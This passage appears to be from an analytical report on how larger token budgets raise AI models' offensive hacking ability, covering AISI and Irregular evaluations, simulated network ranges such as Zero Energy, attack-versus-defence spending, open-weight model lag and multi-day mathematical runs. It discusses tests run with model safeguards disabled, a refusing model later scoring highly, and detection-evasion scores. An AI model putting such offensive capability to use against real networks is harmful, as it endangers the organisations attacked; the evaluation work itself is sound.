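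These long runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. In a related study of simulated company networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

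AISI illustrates the problem for safety testing with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. These figures do not describe a particular model, but they show what a straight line implies. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. It needs another 20 points to reach 50%:

50 million × 2^(20/5.4) ≈ 650 million tokens

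If costs grew in proportion, the average run would cost about $130 instead of $10. Someone with one target could easily afford that. A tester who ran all 71 tasks five times would pay about $46,000 instead of $3,600.

The line cannot continue forever, because success rates stop at 100%. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, found a better shape in *EdgeBench* (2026). It ran five models on 134 long tasks for 12 hours each and averaged their scores. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time fitted the averages with a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. The formula is:

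S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β sets how steep the curve is. If the same shape applies to tokens, AISI's two illustrative points are compatible with very different forecasts:

| Assumed curve through 5% and 30% | Tokens needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 650 million |
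| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 180 million |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | 430 million |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | Never reaches 50% |

The figure of 650 million tokens is therefore not a cautious estimate, since a model could reach 50% with less than a third of that budget or never reach 50% at all. More measurements would narrow the range, but forecasts so far have extrapolated much less far. ByteDance Seed used the first 6.5 hours of its runs to predict scores at up to 12 hours, with errors below one point. That forecast covered less than one doubling of time, while going from 50 million to 650 million tokens takes almost four doublings.

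ByteDance Seed's averages were also smooth, but individual tasks showed long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs, so performance on a single dangerous task is harder to forecast than a benchmark average.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 paper from AISI, offers an explanation for the steady rise. It compares the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks from AISI and 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets, the number of tokens needed rose with the human time, roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets models solve some longer tasks, which keeps the average score rising.

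AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. These round numbers grow roughly a thousandfold at each step, which is faster than the power law suggests. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour week would need 40 times as many as an hour-long task. The rule is useful for order-of-magnitude estimates at most.

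One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, fits the general pattern. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, so a cap of 2.5 million would have stopped every model near the beginning. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete the network was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

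But this relation does not always hold. Mythos Preview also solved all six of AISI's exercises estimated to take people eight hours or more, in every run, within 2.5 million tokens each. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, each would have needed at least 12 million. Some tasks that take people a long time are evidently quick for a model, and AISI expects the minimum to shift as models improve. The analysis includes only tasks that at least one model solved, so it cannot show how many tokens the remaining tasks need, or whether any number would be enough.

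### One long run or many short ones

A person with 50 million tokens can use them in one run or divide them among 25 runs of 2 million. In AISI's illustration, the long run succeeds 30% of the time and each short run succeeds 5% of the time. If every task had that same 5% chance, the pass@k formula would give a 72% chance that at least one of the 25 short runs succeeds. But the formula overestimates success when a model keeps failing the same tasks.

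The relation between human time and tokens suggests that this often happens in hacking, because a model cannot finish a long task in a short run, however many times it tries. The cost per success, which AISI and Irregular calculated by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, also supports this. On difficult tasks, it was high at small budgets, fell as the budget grew, and then rose again because the longest runs often continued after the model had made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end.

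McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, using tasks other than hacking. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the average score rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs. Continuous work also did better than independent restarts on EdgeBench. Newer models seem to be better at using a long run, and the Sable story describes an extreme form of this improvement.

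### A horizon of two hours or fourteen

In AISI's July study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The best models' sevenfold increase from 20 times the tokens means their horizon grew by about 57%, on average, with each doubling of the budget.

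The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. With the extra tokens, the best models reached the limit of what the suite can measure. The estimate is an extrapolation, since it is longer than any task in the suite, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In May, it had said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It produced the July estimate with a statistical model that accounts for runs cut off by the budget, but the model cannot make up for the lack of longer tasks.

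Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily at longer lengths. A tenfold improvement from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If hacking tasks behave in the same way, going from 2 hours to 14 is a substantial gain. But a trend that starts among short tasks may look faster than it is, and in AISI's tests at the usual cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only 16 minutes.

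The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In the news report *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, The Decoder read the doubling times from AISI's chart as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 at the smaller one. At the midpoints of those ranges, the time horizon would grow about sixteenfold in six months at the larger budget and about fivefold at the smaller one.

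Even the slower rate is faster than AISI's earlier estimates. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. A study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with a budget of 2 million tokens, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of about three hours. The two groups used different tasks and found similar rates at small budgets, but only AISI has estimated the rate at a large budget.

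The 60% difference arises because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap understates their ability more than it understates that of older models. It is not a trend break, because both trend lines describe the same period. In a July note on how to measure ability, METR (2026) similarly concluded that a model's score is enough on its own if it hardly changes with spending, but that the measure has to account for spending if it brings large gains.

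### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher capability curve because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two runs, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that a solution takes.

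Their statistical estimates imply the following differences between the oldest and newest models tested, for tasks of average difficulty. The hacking models date from April 2025 to April 2026 and the others from May 2025 to March 2026:

| Test | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +60 points | No clear change |
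| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |

AI models became better at hacking in all three ways within a year. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on harder tasks, so many exercises went from almost certain failure to frequent success. A small change in the success rate per step can produce this kind of threshold jump between models. The FrontierMath figures are less certain because the researchers used only twelve problems.

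AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models each solve a task half the time, the newer one will score lower in 38% of comparisons with five runs each. Other reversals may be real, in which case a developer cannot assume that a new model is safe on a task because its predecessor was, or that it has kept all its predecessor's abilities.

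Studies disagree somewhat about whether newer models gain more from each additional token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful budget had grown over time, but it found no consistent trend in the gain per token and found plateaus in models from every release period. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' curves were clearly steeper in hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly steeper in the other three tests. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking exercises, so any plateau there lies beyond the tested range.

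### Where extra tokens help

The June paper's comparison of fields shows how unusual hacking is. McFadyen and colleagues looked up the budgets that published tests normally use and measured how much the six models gained beyond them. For the two software tests, which usually limit time or turns instead of tokens, they converted the limits into tokens and started from the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the number of doublings:

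| Test | Usual budget | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

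Scores on TerminalBench barely rose, but its token budget grew by less than 50%. Per doubling of the budget, they rose more than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench is the clearest case of a true plateau in these tests, since a 625-fold increase in the budget had almost no effect on scores. Models differed widely on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average.

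AISI's July blog post seems to contradict this result for software. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Both results can be true because they start from different budgets. One million tokens is well below the most generous published limits for these tests, so most of the 25% gain falls within a range that McFadyen and colleagues treat as normal. Someone could therefore make software tests look sensitive or insensitive to thinking time by choosing a different baseline.

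AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written. A model giving medical advice in HealthBench has no tools and no patient to observe, so it has little to guide it as it uses more tokens.

The June study's two feedback conditions test part of this explanation. In one, the harness returned whether each answer was right, or a score on HealthBench. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Repeated answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16 with and 13 without on SWE-Bench Pro. The other tests showed no statistically clear difference, perhaps because a model working on FrontierMath or TerminalBench can already check much of its work by running code.

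In every run of the hacking tests, AISI told the models when they had succeeded. Models wouldn't get this feedback in many real tasks, but it is less artificial in hacking than in medicine, because an intruder who gains access to a protected file usually knows it. A more important difference from real attacks is that failed attempts have no consequences in these exercises. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, and a run of 50 million tokens gives a model many chances to make such a mistake. AISI says its suite covers only some of the skills that a real attack requires, and it leaves open how well the results apply to defended systems.

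McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness for all models and describe their results as a lower bound. AISI and Irregular also caution that their samples show that success rises with budget but are too small to measure the success rates precisely. Larger samples are expensive at these budgets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that by August some tests of leading models needed hundreds of millions of tokens. The institute released a tool that stops testing a task once its result is precise enough.

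### Attack and defence

If extra thinking helped attackers and defenders equally, larger budgets might not change the balance between them. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared the effects on attack and defence in *Beyond Success Rate*, a July study independent of AISI. They tested attack with Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and defence with 31 questions about two past intrusions, which the models answered by searching recorded security logs. They set budgets in dollars and ran each task three times.

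They concluded that extra spending improved attack but did little for defence. Their clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model. Its success rate on attack tasks rose from 76% with a cap of $0.80 per task to 86% with a cap of $2.10. On defence tasks, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, which is well within the margin of error.

The results for other models are less consistent. Kassianik and colleagues also took completed runs and calculated what each model would have scored if they had stopped it at $0.80:

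| Model | Attack: $0.80 cap → full budget | Defence: $0.80 cap → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both improved least where they already scored above 90% and had little room to improve. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained 4 points on defence, but its attack runs were capped at $0.75, so the effect of spending more than $0.80 on attack was not measured. DeepSeek V4 Flash is therefore the only model that had room to improve on both attack and defence but gained only on attack.

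Two features of the defence test may also have reduced the measured benefit of larger budgets. The logs and questions have been public for years, and some models seem to have learned the answers in training. Without any tools or context, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%. More spending does not improve an answer that a model already remembers. The harness limited each run to 250 messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached that limit in 8 of 93 runs at the lower budget and 14 at the higher one, so it could not always use the extra money.

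Kassianik and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for a real difference between attack and defence tasks. More money gives a model more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start on attack tasks, but on defence tasks it often pays for more searches after the model has already overlooked the important record. The study is too small to establish that longer thinking favours attackers, and its defence tasks involve answering questions about an old intrusion, which is very different from stopping one in progress.

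Refusals made a larger difference than budgets in the same study. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attack runs and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model scored 87.2%, a gain of 78 points that no budget increase in the study came close to matching. Other conditions may have changed between the two tests, so verification may not explain the whole gain. Still, a longer run can help an attacker only if the model doesn't refuse the task.

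## Two simulated networks and the gains between models

More thinking time raises hacking scores gradually, but some new models have raised them abruptly. The clearest examples come from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack instead of exploiting a single weakness. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every run they finished.

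### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI built a 32-step route through it. The model starts with access to the network and must take full control of it. Nobody actively defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its 10 attempts. Both had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, an industrial-systems range that no earlier model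 had finished.

The first result could be due to chance. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about 11% of the time. The same calculation for the newer version's six successes gives about 0.5%, so chance is a poor explanation for that result.

### Hacking ability without hacking lessons

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws in real software, it scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's account is right, leaving hacking out of training is not enough to prevent a model from becoming good at it. Developers could still anticipate the ability, because exploiting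 software depends heavily on programming skill, which they measure closely.

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at developing exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. They were most concerned that it could turn individual flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for releasing the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

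### Months ahead of the trend

In February 2026, AISI estimated a 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks, and leaving out any single model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend substantially, but it is hard to say by how much because almost none of the tasks were still difficult for them. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest exercises at the usual token cap, and solved the sixth every time without the cap. Mythos Preview solved all six with the cap in place.

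Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers a better measure, a single score built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. By this score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). At AISI's doubling rate, a 7-month lead roughly means completing tasks 2.8 times as long as expected, and a 3-month lead means tasks 1.6 times as long.

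This is good evidence that Mythos Preview broke the trend and weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 did. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated departure from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its July results suggest a faster trend, with a doubling time of roughly two to three months at the same token cap, although the same two models probably influence that estimate a good deal.

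Epoch AI also treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate skills. Mythos Preview was clearly far ahead at developing exploits, but its lead in finding flaws was uncertain. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the surge may reflect how much was spent on searching. The model added little where other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. More inference compute can therefore cause a sudden rise in real effects without an equally sudden rise in ability.

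### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to build its next major test, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network keeps corporate, management and research accounts in separate systems, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its computers. The models had no login details, and their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Nobody planted a route, so there was no guarantee that one existed.

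AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects news coverage that compared these five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test, since building a test is a different task from passing it. AISI has no figure for how long human attackers would need.

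Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI, which built the range, had expected it to last "for a lot longer", but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 adds that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing.

### What 12 of 12 establishes

A perfect score in twelve runs does not mean that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, it solves all twelve with probability p¹². A standard 95% confidence interval excludes any rate that would produce such a score less than 2.5% of the time:

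p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test is therefore probably above about 74%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts, so its true rate is probably above about 72%. The results show that the newer model is faster and cheaper, but they do not show that it is more reliable.

The difference between a 74% and a 100% success rate matters little to an attacker. With a 74% chance per attempt, an attacker would fail twice in a row only about 7% of the time, provided the first failure did not alert the network's owners.

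The calculation also applies to only one network. Twelve runs against Zero Energy sample the model's behaviour twelve times, but they test it against only one hardened company. If the range happens to contain a weakness that these models are good at exploiting, they could solve it every time and still fail against most similar networks. One run on each of ten different networks would be better evidence of the danger to companies in general than ten more runs on this one.

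### A head start and no defenders

AISI also intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a setup error let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. They still had no login details, but according to Thesis9, AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold inside. If a model could get that foothold only half the time, the lower limit for the whole attack would fall from 74% to 37%. AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

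Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or shut an intruder out. A median run of 15 hours would give such a team a long time to react. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and it lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it did not work properly in the simulation. The lack of users and cloud services could have made the attack easier or harder than on a real network, since a larger and messier network takes longer to explore but offers more ways in.

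*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra restricts high-risk hacking help more tightly. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users and monitors how they use it. The test therefore measures what the model can do, but not how easily a criminal could get it to do so or how much the models would help a human attacker.

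Even with these limits, the result is serious under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI counts Zero Energy as evidence for the Critical rating.

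A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests a lower limit on the model's abilities. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time it completed a run, so the two groups evidently mean different things by "hardened". Given the missing updates, the disabled Windows protections and the setup error, Zero Energy is probably easier to attack than the best-defended real networks but harder than many ordinary ones.

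### Neither more thinking nor a known amount of training

A large inference budget does not explain why some models succeeded and others did not. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones months earlier. In the Sable story, one night of thinking produces almost 16,000 times as many vectors. The newer of the two Astra models also spent less than half as much per success as the older one. Thinking time may still matter for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI acknowledges might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

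That leaves training as the likelier cause, but the evidence does not show whether more compute or better methods made the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how much compute they used to train each model in these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining loss is much lower than GPT-5.5's, so a better base model probably contributed, but reinforcement learning may have contributed as much or more. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol has a further weakness. OpenAI's Sol line is cheaper than its Astra line, so the models may differ in size as well as generation.

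Training can also change a model's results without a new product. Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking and that the later April version was much stronger. A government that tests only the first version it receives could miss much of the gain.

### Small gains per step, or a new skill

The jump might come from small gains in accuracy per step, as in the earlier 32-step arithmetic. The Last Ones happens to have 32 steps, so its results allow a rough check of that reading. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then:

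p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

The success rate per step, p, can be worked out from each model's average, and p³² then gives the share of runs that the model should finish:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (first version tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Implied success per step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Predicted share of runs finished | 22% | 46% |
| Runs actually finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

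Halving the error rate per step is enough to double the predicted share of finished runs, so the interpretation broadly holds. But both models finished fewer runs than predicted. With ten attempts each, that could be bad luck, or a few steps could be much harder than the rest. AISI saw something similar on Cooling Tower, where the first version of Mythos Preview it tested got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. If one hard step blocks a model, improving at a single skill can let it reach the rest of the attack, and the average error rate across all steps will give less warning of that jump.

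Irregular's tests of separate skills show a similar pattern for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Those gaps look small next to the gap on Zero Energy. But if an attack needed 32 steps, each as hard for Sol as one of these tests, Sol would complete it about 14% of the time with a 94% success rate per step, and less than 1% of the time with an 85% rate. The assumptions in this calculation favor the theory, since each of Irregular's tests is a small exercise of its own and Zero Energy has no fixed list of steps.

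On a third skill, evading detection, the two models scored about the same, at 52% and 51%. Evading detection matters in real attacks, but Zero Energy tested it only against automated protection. If an intruder had to get past an alert security team three times, with a 52% chance each time, it would get through all three about 14% of the time, however good its other skills were.

A rival explanation is that the Astra models acquired a skill their predecessors lacked. AISI reports that they treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, but those had planted routes that a model could complete with known techniques and little original research. The new behaviour may therefore be partly a product of the new test. Knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, and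 whether it tried the same approach before failing, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Results from several models on one difficult test suggest that gains between models are gradual. Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests whole attacks, and Epoch AI's figures count only complete runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%, so there were intermediate stages even under all-or-nothing scoring. On Zero Energy, AISI tested no model between the one that always failed and the one that always succeeded, so an intermediate stage could exist without appearing in the results.

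Small gains per step therefore explain much of the jump on The Last Ones and could explain the jump on Zero Energy, where there is less evidence. Either way, AISI went abruptly from a test that the best available model could not pass to one that no longer distinguished the next two models, and it had not forecast the change correctly.

### How quickly open models follow

OpenAI can restrict who uses GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, but users of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's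 *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, which overlaps with AISI's estimate but does not show that the gap was still closing.

The gap in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the leading model can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model six months behind can. If it doubles every 2.6 months, the leader's tasks are about five times as long. Defenders then have to prepare for a larger change in the same six months.

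OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If a lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. Nobody has yet shown that an open model can solve Zero Energy, and a lag measured on standard benchmarks may not apply to a test that requires original research. But once such a model exists, any user will be able to disable its safeguards, so their absence will no longer be a special condition of the test.

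Weaker open models can already do some of this work. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Such an attack doesn't require finding a new flaw, because the fix reveals where the flaw is. Developers can defend against it by delivering updates to users sooner.

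## Runs lasting days in mathematics and cryptography

GPT-6.2 Astra usually solved AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day. In mathematics, developers have let groups of AI agents work for several days, and since September 2026 some of these runs have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If long thinking produces kinds of results that short thinking does not, these runs should show it. Companies have published detailed figures for some of the runs and almost nothing about others, including the most famous one.

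### 130 billion tokens in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, and the question became one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the motion can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed grows without limit in a finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

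Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for the run. The agents reached their solution about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On this problem alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The cost of the internal model is not public, but those tokens would cost $6.5 million at the GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used for the wider effort.

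TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents in its headline. If all 10,000 worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent one message for every 48,000 tokens. Together they wrote about a ninth as many tokens as the fictional Sable produces vectors in its night. The Navier–Stokes run was unusual mainly for how many agents worked together. No single agent did an extraordinary amount of thinking, since AISI's hacking tests allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, including text the model read.

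OpenAI started working on the problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been resolved. It later realised that the rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. Even a rumour helps a lab decide which problem is worth millions of dollars of computation. If the earlier work also influenced OpenAI's approach, the 88 hours do not include all of the thinking behind the result.

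### A proof on the third day

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009 to find out whether quantum computers have a large advantage on random inputs. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The conjecture says that any such polynomial either barely varies or has at least one influential bit, which noticeably changes the result on average when flipped.

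If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, working out what remains of the polynomial, and repeating until the remainder hardly varies. The number of reads then grows only as a fixed power of T, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced the proof in November. PSI ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system. During the third day, the system completed a proof that Lean accepted. It improved the result twice while working on related problems. PSI's description of the run does not give the number of instances, the tokens, the cost or the amount of human guidance. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture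 proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know what PSI's system contributed compared with the model. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. Four researchers had settled a special case in August.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

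Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. There are no public figures for the number of agents, the number of tokens, the cost or the length of any single run. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's announcement gives a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. That timeline traces how the idea developed over six weeks, but does not show how long Claude worked on it.

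Another Anthropic project allows a rough guess at part of the cost. In August, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which Anthropic says was expected to take years. The result was 13 million lines long. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives the total as about six billion output tokens, or $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. At that rate of about 460 tokens per line, 17 million lines would take about 8 billion tokens and cost about $400,000. This estimate covers only writing the proof in Lean, not discovering it.

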